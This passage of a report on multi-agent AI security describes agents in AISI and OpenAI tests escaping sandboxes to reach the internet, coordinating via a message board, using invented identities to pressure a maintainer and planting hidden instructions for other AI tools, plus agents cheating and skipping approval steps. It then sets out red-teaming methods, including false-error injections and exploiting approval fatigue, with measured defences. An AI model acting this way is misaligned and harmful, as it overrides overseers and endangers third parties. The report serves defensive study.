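For Mythos 5, the rate was about 21 per cent. But the runs did not all start from the same position, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to a sustained effort by one agent, so the nine runs are weaker evidence than nine unconnected ones would be.

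The conditions also made such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake does not explain every case. AISI is not sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

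In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Pillar's research on adk-python left open whether a false record of approval would deceive a real reviewer. One refusal doesn't settle that question, and praise from strangers is easier to dismiss than a forged comment from a colleague. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

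### Whether these cases belong with hijacking

Goal hijack requires an attacker, so the term does not apply to these agents. Identity escalation and unexpected code execution can happen without one, and both happened at Hugging Face, where agents gained the permissions of more powerful accounts and ran code that neither their operator nor Hugging Face intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which places some of the fault in the models as well as in the security around them.

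The message board blurs the distinction between these break-ins and goal hijack. An agent that arrived on 11 July read text from other agents and began working on an attack unrelated to its own target. The mechanism resembles that of the infections Lee and Tiwari studied. In its technical report, OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes. METR found that 25 of the 100 agents it examined gave another agent's assignment or the division of work as a reason for joining.

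Still, most of these agents had probably been looking for a way to cheat before they found the board. The messages gave them a method and a target more than a new aim. Calling the breach a goal hijack would focus attention on the messages, even though the first agents had tried to get past their limits without reading any.

One category of failure can also lead to another. In AISI's test, an agent that nobody had hijacked planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find. If one of those tools had obeyed them, its owner would have suffered an ordinary prompt injection, with an AI agent as the attacker.

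### Remedies for both

Defences that look for hostile text do little against an agent that starts breaking rules by itself, because the agent's task contains no such text. The rule David C relays would not lower the agent's privileges either, because the task comes from the agent's own operator.

Restricting what an agent can access is effective regardless of why it misbehaves. If each of OpenAI's agents had used a separate package service with no route to the internet, they could not have coordinated or reached Hugging Face that way. OpenAI has removed the shared service from that research environment. It is also restricting network access with several independent controls, so that one unknown flaw does not let agents reach the internet. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its tests.

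Monitoring also applies to both, but only if someone acts on the alerts. OpenAI says its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff also received the June alert and let the test continue. Under the new procedure, teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

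Other remedies address only the agent's own behaviour. AISI is adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. An agent could also have an accepted way to report that a task is impossible, so that stopping does not count as failure. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment, which reinforced the habit. It is changing its training to discourage this.

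Instructions may also help. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and even a small remaining rate matters when thousands of agents run at once. One per cent of the 700 attackers would be seven, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers.

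## How red teams test multi-agent systems

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Most of the researchers above wanted to know whether an attack could work at all, so one success was enough. A company that runs its own agents also needs to know how often an attack would work, and which agent or handover to change to prevent it. That takes a planned series of runs in which the testers count failed attacks as carefully as successful ones.

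### Mapping the system

Testers begin by mapping the agents, their credentials and the paths text can travel. For the printer-paper system, they would draw three agents and four arrows, and list everything each credential gives access to.

Testers look for every place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a shared folder, a memory store or a ticket, because design documents show only the paths that engineers intended. OpenAI's agents found one another through a package service, and a comment thread was the only link between Google's two agents on adk-python. If the code agent saves its results in the folder of purchase records and the browsing agent opens that folder a month later, testers need to add that path to the map as a fifth arrow.

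They also ask each agent which tools it has. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that many of its red team's most damaging attacks depended on learning such details, and that asking the system directly was often enough. If an agent's answer doesn't match its settings, the testers should check before they dismiss it as made up. The Gemini agent on adk-python did have the command tool it listed.

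### Choosing an attacker and a place for the text

Testers state which attacker they are imitating, because a good result against one is little evidence of how the system would do against another. A hostile supplier can change the text of the price page but has no account and cannot read the messages between agents. An employee who wants another department's data types the request herself.

Red teams also state what the attacker knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition whose participants saw the agent's conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A malicious supplier would have to discover or guess both, but a former employee might already know them, so testing with a well-informed attacker is still useful.

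The natural place for the hostile text is the price page, where the supplier would put it. This gives the rate for the whole chain, but that rate can hide two weak agents behind a strong one. Let r₁ be the share of runs in which the browsing agent's report carries the instruction, r₂ the share of those in which the orchestrator turns it into a task, and r₃ the share of those in which the code agent runs the program. Then

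success rate of the whole attack = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Suppose the three values are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9, so the attack succeeds in about 4 per cent of runs. If the company then gives the browsing agent a new model that reports pages more fully, r₁ might rise to 0.8 and the success rate to 65 per cent, even though the agent that runs programs has not changed.

Testers can find such weaknesses by also planting the instruction at later steps, in a fake report to the orchestrator and a fake task for the code agent. The fakes must read like the agents' real messages, or r₂ and r₃ will be wrong.

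### Deciding what counts as success

A system's final answer is a poor guide to whether an attack worked. In Malla and Siby's experiment, the system warned the user about the attack in most of the runs where it leaked login tokens. A better measure is an effect that someone can observe outside the model, such as a file appearing on a server.

In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a model judged whether the agent's answer concealed it. An attack usually had to pass both checks to count as successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its published attack success rate is 8.5 per cent because only about half of those attacks also passed the second check. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter did, so the rate of harmful actions was roughly four times the published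 0.5 per cent. The harmful action should be the main measure, because a stolen credential is just as useful to the thief if the agent mentions the theft afterwards. Concealment still matters to a company that relies on its staff to notice attacks.

The printer-paper company could run one test for each of the three failures. It would use a copy of the system with invented records and credentials that give no access to real systems.

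| Failure | What the planted text asks for | What counts as success | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A visit to a second test page that has nothing to do with paper | That page's server logs a visit | The same link, with no instruction to open it |
| Identity escalation | A figure from an invented record in another department's database | The database logs that the service account read the record | No planted text, but a locked purchase folder |
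| Unexpected code execution | A harmless program that writes a marker file containing a number unique to the run | The file appears on the code agent's test server | The same page without the request to run anything |

The comparison runs show whether the agents would have acted the same way without an attack. If a browsing agent opens any link it sees, a logged visit does not prove a hijack. The locked folder recreates the obstacle from the previous section. If the code agent reads another department's record in that run, the escalation is real but no attacker caused it, so better filtering of web pages would not prevent it.

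When red teams test a copy of a system, the copy also has to match the original. Pillar loosened the triage agent's standing instructions in its replica of gemini-cli, which left room for doubt about whether the same attack would work on the real one.

Finally, the testers measure how well the agents do their ordinary work, because a code agent that refused every task would pass all three tests but never give the employee her price comparison. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documents a widely used set of tests that measures how well an agent completes its tasks and resists attacks. The printer-paper company would check the price comparison in runs with and without an attack. If the marker file appears but the employee still gets the right figure, she has no reason to suspect an attack.

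### How many runs are enough

Suppose the testers run the code-execution test ten times and the marker file never appears. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest rate that would still produce ten failures at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

An attack that fails in all ten test runs could still work one time in four, since the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is 26 per cent. For larger numbers of runs the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs, so it takes about 300 runs without a successful attack to bring it down to 1 per cent.

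Even a low rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time, tried 50 times independently, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A supplier could make those 50 attempts for nothing by changing its page each time an agent visits.

OpenAI's programme for rewarding reports of hijacked agents accepts only behaviour that occurs at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes this attack.

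Both calculations assume that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes trying five kinds of attack 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some cases must therefore have had a much lower chance of success than the average, and repeating the same text in those cases achieved little. A tester who reports only the average would miss the cases where the attack always succeeds and those where it almost never does.

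One run can also affect later ones. In AISI's cyber tests, later agents found messages and accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Testers should therefore clear the agents' memory and shared files before each run, unless they are testing whether a planted instruction survives. To test that, they plant the instruction on the page in one run, remove it, and look for the marker file in the next run.

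A large number of failed attacks is stronger evidence, but it must be interpreted with the same care. Willison (2026) reports a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval to extract secrets from his OpenClaw assistant by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts on the assistant, which used Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.05 per cent.

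That is an impressive result for one assistant with strict instructions about email, but it applies only to the kind of email those people wrote. A more skilled attacker might have written something else. The count of leaked secrets also doesn't measure usefulness, since an assistant that ignored every email would have scored just as well.

### Fixed lists of attacks

Testing with a fixed list of attacks takes little effort and lets a company compare this month's system with last month's. But developers can train a model to resist published attacks, so a good score may not show that the model would resist new ones.

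CAISI used AgentDojo to measure this gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK's AISI developed new attacks against that model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, although the testers had written them only for office tasks.

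CAISI had added a test much like the marker file. The agent had a command line in a container, and the attack succeeded if the agent downloaded and ran a program from an untrusted address. This attack had a high success rate and could have led to many other attacks. Another of the five only made the agent send an innocuous email. The average success rate of 57 per cent weighted both equally, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each harmful task separately.

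The model is now two years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a much newer experiment that found a similar gap. It reports that fixed attacks had largely stopped working on frontier models by the middle of 2025. Attacks that people had written for public competitions now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then had a group of 16 AI agents search for new attacks, with at most 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

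Results for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, depended on which model attacked it. Weaker Gemini models succeeded in almost none of the scenarios within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted every attack in only one scenario.

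| Model under attack by Gemini 4 Argon | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

These figures count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so they don't mean that a third of all attacks on Argon succeed. The planted text also asked for something harmless and unrelated, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model follows planted text separately from whether it can recognise a harmful act. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction to send out passwords.

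For the Gemini models in these tests, the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test with the protections on, a version of their method broke an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with at most 25 attempts per scenario. An existing open-source attack tool succeeded in 2. The smaller test is the better guide to a deployed system, and it suggests that the protections and the nature of the goal matter a great deal. A company using only the open-source tool would have missed some successful attacks.

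A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking whether a new model or setting has reintroduced an old vulnerability. To find new vulnerabilities, the company needs human or AI attackers who can see why an attempt failed and change the next one.

### What the public competitions measure

Competitions supply many such attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran its first contest with the UK's AISI in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and 62,000 successes, across 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a user persuades an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The Decoder reports that every model failed at least once in every category, and that attacks succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time on average. That average must be calculated differently from the overall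 success rate, since 62,000 out of 1.8 million is 3.4 per cent.

In the indirect injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the success rate depended heavily on which attempts were counted. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. However, participants could try an attack as often as they liked before asking for a verdict, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging. The success rate among those was 12.8 per cent, but this counts only attacks that participants already thought had worked. The 3.2 per cent figure is closer to an attacker's experience of trial and error.

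Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5 per cent of attempts, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, in 8.5 per cent. Participants still attacked Opus 4.5 successfully in 13 of 37 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, whose authors helped with the analysis, reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

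The researchers then tried some of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the others. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. A red team with limited time can therefore learn more by developing its attacks on the most resistant model it has, since attacks collected from weak models will make a strong one look safer than it is.

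Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because participants knew more than real attackers usually would. The participants' extra knowledge supports that claim, but Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that more capable attackers are possible. The rules also gave participants only one place to plant text and one response from the agent, so an attacker who could return over several days might do better.

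Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new version in October with $300,000 in prizes. The Beam report also describes a three-week Gray Swan contest against "production agent harnesses", the software around the model in real products. Such a contest can reveal mistakes in permissions and settings, which caused much of the trouble on AgentCore and adk-python. Reflection, which makes Beam, co-sponsors the three-week contest and calls it the most realistic yet.

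### What tests of single agents miss

The 2025 contests and CAISI's tests tested one agent at a time against an attacker. If the printer-paper company tested its three agents this way, the orchestrator might refuse a tester who asked for malware directly, and all three agents could pass. The false error that Triedman and colleagues used could still work, because none of these tests gives the orchestrator a report from the browsing agent.

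Malla and Siby found a large difference between testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone and testing it in a team. Microsoft warns that "model-level evaluation alone" will not reveal failures of trust between agents, and that testers have to follow complete tasks through the whole system.

Microsoft's warning comes from the second edition of its list of the ways agents fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced the first, which the company based largely on interviews and on reasoning about possible attacks. The edition of June 2026 adds seven categories after a year of attacks on deployed systems. In "inter-agent trust escalation", a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it doesn't have, and the orchestrator believes it. "Goal hijacking" is narrower than the term used here, because Microsoft applies it only when the planted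 instruction seems to fit the agent's task and the agent is not otherwise fully compromised. The other additions are:

- malicious plugins and other outside components
- hidden text aimed at agents that operate a screen
- false information placed early in a long session
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- agents that reveal their own internal design

Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Some attacks bypassed the approval step. The printer-paper company should therefore attack its own approval step too, with a realistic number of requests and with staff who have other work to do.

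The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is closer to a manual for testers than Microsoft's list, which is meant as a way of thinking about threats. *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)*, a third-party summary, describes the guide's 12 threat categories and four phases of work: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. According to *CSA Playbook Empowers Continuous Red‑Teaming of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), the categories include permission hijacking, memory poisoning and collusion between agents, and each comes with test scenarios and ways to measure the result. The guide appeared in May 2025, before almost all the product flaws described above, so a team that follows its procedure would do well to take its list of threats from Microsoft's newer edition.

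| Source | What a red team gets from it | Latest edition or round | Several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's guide | A procedure and test scenarios | May 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Types of failure, with findings from deployed systems | June 2026 | Yes |
| CAISI's hijacking tests | Test tasks and measured success rates | January 2025, updated that December | No |
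| Gray Swan's competitions | New attacks and a comparison of models | October 2026 | Not in the published 2025 results |

The best-measured results therefore concern single agents, while the advice on teams of agents consists mainly of categories and procedures.

### Fourteen routes into six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, the September 2026 study mentioned in connection with worms, tries to fill this gap with measurements. Its single author listed 14 routes of attack and tried all of them on a system of six agents. Three go through the user's input, four through the results of tools, such as web pages, four through messages between agents, and three through manipulating the orchestrator so that the effects spread. The last seven do not exist in a system with one agent, so testing each agent alone would miss half of the routes.

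Before the author added defences, 31.2 per cent of injections succeeded. Those delivered through tool results succeeded more often, at 43 per cent. The study also reports that 67 per cent of the agents, or four out of six, could be led to act outside their assigned role in at least one way, although their standing instructions prohibited this. One more or one fewer vulnerable agent would have changed the figure to 83 or 50 per cent, so it can't be used to estimate how common the weakness is among other agents.

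Four defences together reduced the overall success rate to 4.2 per cent.

| Defence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signing messages and recording where their content came from | Attacks through messages between agents fell by 91% |
| Cleaning text as it enters and leaves each agent | Attacks through tool results fell by 78% |
| Giving each agent only the tools its role needs | No privilege escalation succeeded |
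| Watching for unusual messages between agents | Caught 84% of attacks that spread through the orchestrator |

The reduction of almost seven-eighths is substantial, but the remaining 4.2 per cent success rate is an average over routes, and attackers can choose the route that works best. If cleaning cut the 43 per cent success rate for attacks through tool results by 78 per cent, about 9 per cent of those attacks still succeeded, unless the other defences stopped some of them. Even at 4.2 per cent, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

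The study combined signatures with a record of the text's origin. The record probably accounted for most of the benefit, since naming the sender achieved little on its own in Lee and Tiwari's experiment.

The same calculation applies to the zero for privilege escalation as to any other run of failures. But this zero is easier to believe than most because the surrounding software withheld the tools.

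The study's main weakness is that one person assembled both the attacks and the defences. CAISI's increase from 11 to 81 per cent shows how much results can change when attacks are designed for a particular target. Until another team designs attacks for these defences, 4.2 per cent is best read as their result against 14 known routes.

### Practising on FinBot

Beginners can practise attacking a multi-agent system on OWASP's FinBot instead of on a company's real payment system. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes FinBot as a simulated platform on which agents register new suppliers, check for fraud, process invoices and send messages. It is a capture-the-flag game, in which players collect flags like those in ExploitGym. An earlier version, described in OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application*, covered only attacks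 on an agent's goals. The current version also includes data theft, privilege escalation and code execution.

A player can start as a malicious supplier and enter text that may reach the agents working for the platform's administrators and, through shared context, other customers. Players can also act as an administrator and connect the agents to MCP servers that they have tampered with, to see how a false tool description changes what a trusted agent does. Both exercises teach players to examine more than the agent they are talking to.

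FinBot is also used to teach detection. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop in which participants cause an unauthorised transfer of money, trace it from agent to agent in the event logs, and write rules to block the unsafe tool call. SnowFROC's *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action* (2026), a talk built around FinBot, is meant to show signs in those logs that a system is drifting from its task even when its answers look reasonable.

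FinBot's designers made it vulnerable on purpose, so the number of flags a player captures doesn't measure the security of the player's own company. The methods are easier to apply elsewhere. Someone who has followed a false invoice through FinBot's logs will know what to record in the printer-paper test: the input each agent received, the task it passed on, the credential it used and the tool it called.

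## Defences that have been measured

A company can guard a weak handover between two agents with a model that judges whether each message fits the user's request, or with ordinary software that checks each action against rules no agent can change. Software has the better record of stopping harmful actions, but someone has to write the rules, and the rules can also block legitimate work.

### Judging whether a message fits the task

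Some defences have a model read the messages between agents. LlamaFirewall, for example, checks whether each call to an agent is related to the user's objective and likely to further it. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could defeat such checks even when advanced models did the checking.

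They argue that safety and usefulness conflict in a multi-agent system. An orchestrator is useful because it can change its plan when something unexpected happens, but an attacker can fake an unexpected event. When the false error on the supplier's page leads the orchestrator to call the code agent, the call is related to the employee's request and would help complete it if the error were real. A checker strict enough to block that call would also block genuine repairs.

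According to Jha and colleagues, the conflict is worse because definitions of "alignment" are brittle and the checkers have information about only part of what has happened. For instance, a checker that reads the orchestrator's task but not the supplier's page can't identify who wrote the error message.

The conflict is strongest for actions that a task sometimes needs. It is much weaker for actions such as reading salary records, which the price comparison never requires.

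### ControlValve's permitted routes

Jha and colleagues propose ControlValve, a defence that borrows from control-flow integrity, which protects conventional software by confining a program to execution paths worked out in advance.

1. ControlValve generates a graph of the agent calls that the system may make.
2. It generates rules for each call, without needing worked examples.
3. While the agents work, it holds every run to the graph and the rules.

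For the price comparison, the graph might lead from the orchestrator to the browsing agent and back, then to the code agent and back. This would block the direct hand-off in Trail of Bits' demonstration. But the false-error attack uses only permitted calls, so only a rule on the call to the code agent could stop it, such as one that limits the agent to arithmetic on the reported prices.

The protection therefore depends on how well the generated rules describe the job. A rule that allowed any program needed to obtain the prices would no longer block the attack.

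### When the reviewing agent is compromised

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's judgement fails completely. Their system passes each task from a supervisor to a researcher, a validator and an executor. The researcher retrieves information, the validator approves or rejects the task, and the executor acts on a database of email records. Only the researcher and the validator use a language model.

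When authorisation is on, the executor requires a signed, single-use token for the specific task and checks the action against a separate policy before it acts. The policy check does not use the retrieved documents, so text in them cannot change what the policy allows.

The study used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 runs per condition. It covered two attacks:

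- **Memory poisoning:** a compromised routine takes the validator's place and forges an approval. If it has the signing key, it also produces a valid token.
- **Agent hijacking:** the researcher retrieves a document which falsely claims that someone has already approved the task.

Safin and colleagues report these measures:

unsafe action rate = unsafe tasks carried out / all unsafe tasks

legitimate task completion = safe tasks carried out / all safe tasks

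false positive rate = safe tasks blocked / all safe tasks = 1 − legitimate task completion

judgement bypass rate = attacked unsafe tasks that got past the validator's review / all attacked unsafe tasks

They introduced the last one to distinguish a failed review from a harmful action.

| Attack | Authorisation | Unsafe action rate | Judgement bypass rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
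| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking | On, with an added Observer | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

Under memory poisoning, every unsafe task ran without the authorisation check and none ran with it, although the validator stayed compromised. Both results follow largely from the set-up. The compromised routine never called the model, so the 100 per cent rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker could poison a real validator's memory. The policy came from the same labels that marked tasks as unsafe, so it blocked exactly those tasks. A second policy, written without access to the labels, gave the same result, but the same group wrote it and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a compromised validator cannot override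 a correct policy, but not how often a company's policy would be correct.

A further test tried each check separately against an attacker who held the signing key. The token alone was no better than no defence, while the policy alone worked as well as both together. The test used a single seed, but the result makes sense because a signature shows who approved an action, not whether the action is permissible. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, though the study did not test this.

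Agent hijacking never led to an unsafe action, even without authorisation, because the validator treated the claimed approval as suspicious. But the hijacking also caused the validator to refuse about half of the legitimate tasks, so an attacker could use it to disrupt a company's work. Authorisation can't fix this because it can only add refusals.

Safin and colleagues therefore added the Observer, another call to the same model, which removes claims of prior approval from the researcher's summary before the validator reads it. The validator then blocked far fewer safe tasks. It also wrongly approved about three of the 72 unsafe runs, but the policy stopped them all. The Observer cannot authorise anything, so its mistakes do little harm. It would probably do worse against subtler claims, because the false ones in this study were conspicuous.

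### Rules that follow information between agents

The executor's policy considers only the requested action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which also considers what influenced it. Like SEAgent, FORGE records how information moves between agents and tools. One of its rules, in simplified form, is

block action a if a sends something outside, outside text influenced a, and a carries private data

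An event counts as influenced by outside text if any earlier event it depends on was. The rule therefore covers any number of handovers.

The most relevant test for multi-agent systems involved no attacker. Five agents looked for evidence linking drugs to health problems, and were supposed to get approval before consulting a US government database of drug labels. With only written instructions, they made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked each attempt and the agent then registered for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. By the paper's averages, runs with FORGE took 13 per cent longer and cost 20 per cent more.

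Like other limits on access, FORGE works the same way regardless of why an agent skips a step. But it can check only actions that pass through the software it monitors, and it enforces any policy it is given, including a bad one.

### The price comparison under a rule check

Suppose the printer-paper company adds a token check, so that only the orchestrator can sign tasks for the code agent, and a policy that lets the code agent run programs but not access the network or database. The supplier's page then misleads the orchestrator, which signs whatever task results.

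| Task that reaches the code agent | Valid token? | Allowed by the policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the two genuine prices | Yes | Yes | The employee gets her comparison |
| Run a program that the browsing agent sent directly | No | Not checked | Blocked |
| Read another department's database | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Send the purchase records to the supplier | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Subtract a false price that the supplier posted | Yes | Yes | The employee gets a wrong comparison |

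The token stops only the message that bypassed the orchestrator. The policy stops the identity escalation and the theft, even though the orchestrator approved both. Neither stops the last task, because subtracting a price is the same action whether the price is true or false. The employee might then order from a supplier whose paper isn't cheaper.

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers. The agent looks up the price online, and text planted on a web page inflates the amount. A rule ensures that the recipient comes from the user, but the payment satisfies it because Joe is the right recipient. A limit on the amount would reduce the loss, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

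### Identities, credentials and sandboxes

In August 2026 Google published *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), a worked example of a "zero-trust" agent, whose design assumes that an attacker can trick the model. In the example, a customer whose $149 order arrived damaged tells a support agent to refund $10,000 and asks it to run a program that displays the server's settings, which may include secret keys. The design has three layers, each limiting a different failure.

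The first layer limits identity escalation. Each agent has its own service account and signing key, and the database accepts a change only with a valid signature. This prevents another agent from passing off a change as the refund agent's, and lets investigators see which agent made each change. But if the customer hijacks the refund agent, that agent can sign the $10,000 refund, as the attacker with the signing key could in Safin and colleagues' test.

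The second layer addresses unexpected code execution by running the customer's program in a sandbox with no network connection and a five-second time limit. The sandbox contains none of the server's secrets, and the program cannot contact anyone from it. A sandbox must also block indirect routes to the internet, since OpenAI's agents got online through a package service that their sandboxes could use.

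The third layer, a gateway with fixed rules, limits the damage from goal hijack. In the demonstration, it rejects a change to the order unless the command contains the correct amount, $149. It also searches incoming messages for suspicious phrases, but the customer's message would get through the printed code because its wording differs by one word from the nearest phrase on the list and it writes the amount without decimals. This illustrates David C's warning about such lists. The rule about the order's value would still block the refund. Saboo and Dong include tests that the rules work as written, but no attack success rates.

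Short-lived credentials address another part of identity escalation by limiting how attackers can use stolen authority. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes an identity for each agent, with a certificate that lasts 24 hours and access tokens that work only in the agent's own environment. On AgentCore, restricting tokens to that environment would have stopped Zenity from using the agent's credentials on another server, but not from making requests from inside the agent's machine.

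Credential expiry alone gives less protection. In Pillar's attack on gemini-cli, the agent kept its job running so that the token stayed valid, and Zenity needed only a few hours to plant instructions that outlasted the credentials. It may be safer never to give the agent a reusable credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a separate program holds the credential, checks each request and carries out the permitted ones. A hijacked agent can still make harmful requests that its permissions cover, but it can't send the credential to the attacker.

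Tokens can also carry less authority at each handover. *AIP* (2026) reports that a system of this kind rejected all 600 attacks in the paper's own tests and accounted for 0.086 per cent of the total delay in a working multi-agent system. The added delay is therefore a weak reason to leave such checks out.

### Why frequent approval requests fail

ServiceNow's supervised execution leaves the final decision to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well 1,053 paid testers made such decisions. They worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks permission before running commands. In each session, they saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one routine request, but the command never ran.

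The testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands overall. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A model that screens commands in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not protecting their own files, so real users might do better. Those low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during sessions, because they stayed the same throughout.

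Other evidence suggests that people stop reading routine requests. Anthropic says users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved requests that didn't make a command's effect clear; some involved both. For example, a request to run a script may name the file without showing its contents.

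*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 per cent. With fewer requests, the user can spend more time on actions that reach outside the sandbox.

Replacing the person with a model brings back the weakness that Jha and colleagues identified. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were dangerous but not designed to fool the screening model. When the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks for that purpose, the model missed 12 per cent, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test, no prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the screening works, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Anthropic still recommends that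 people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

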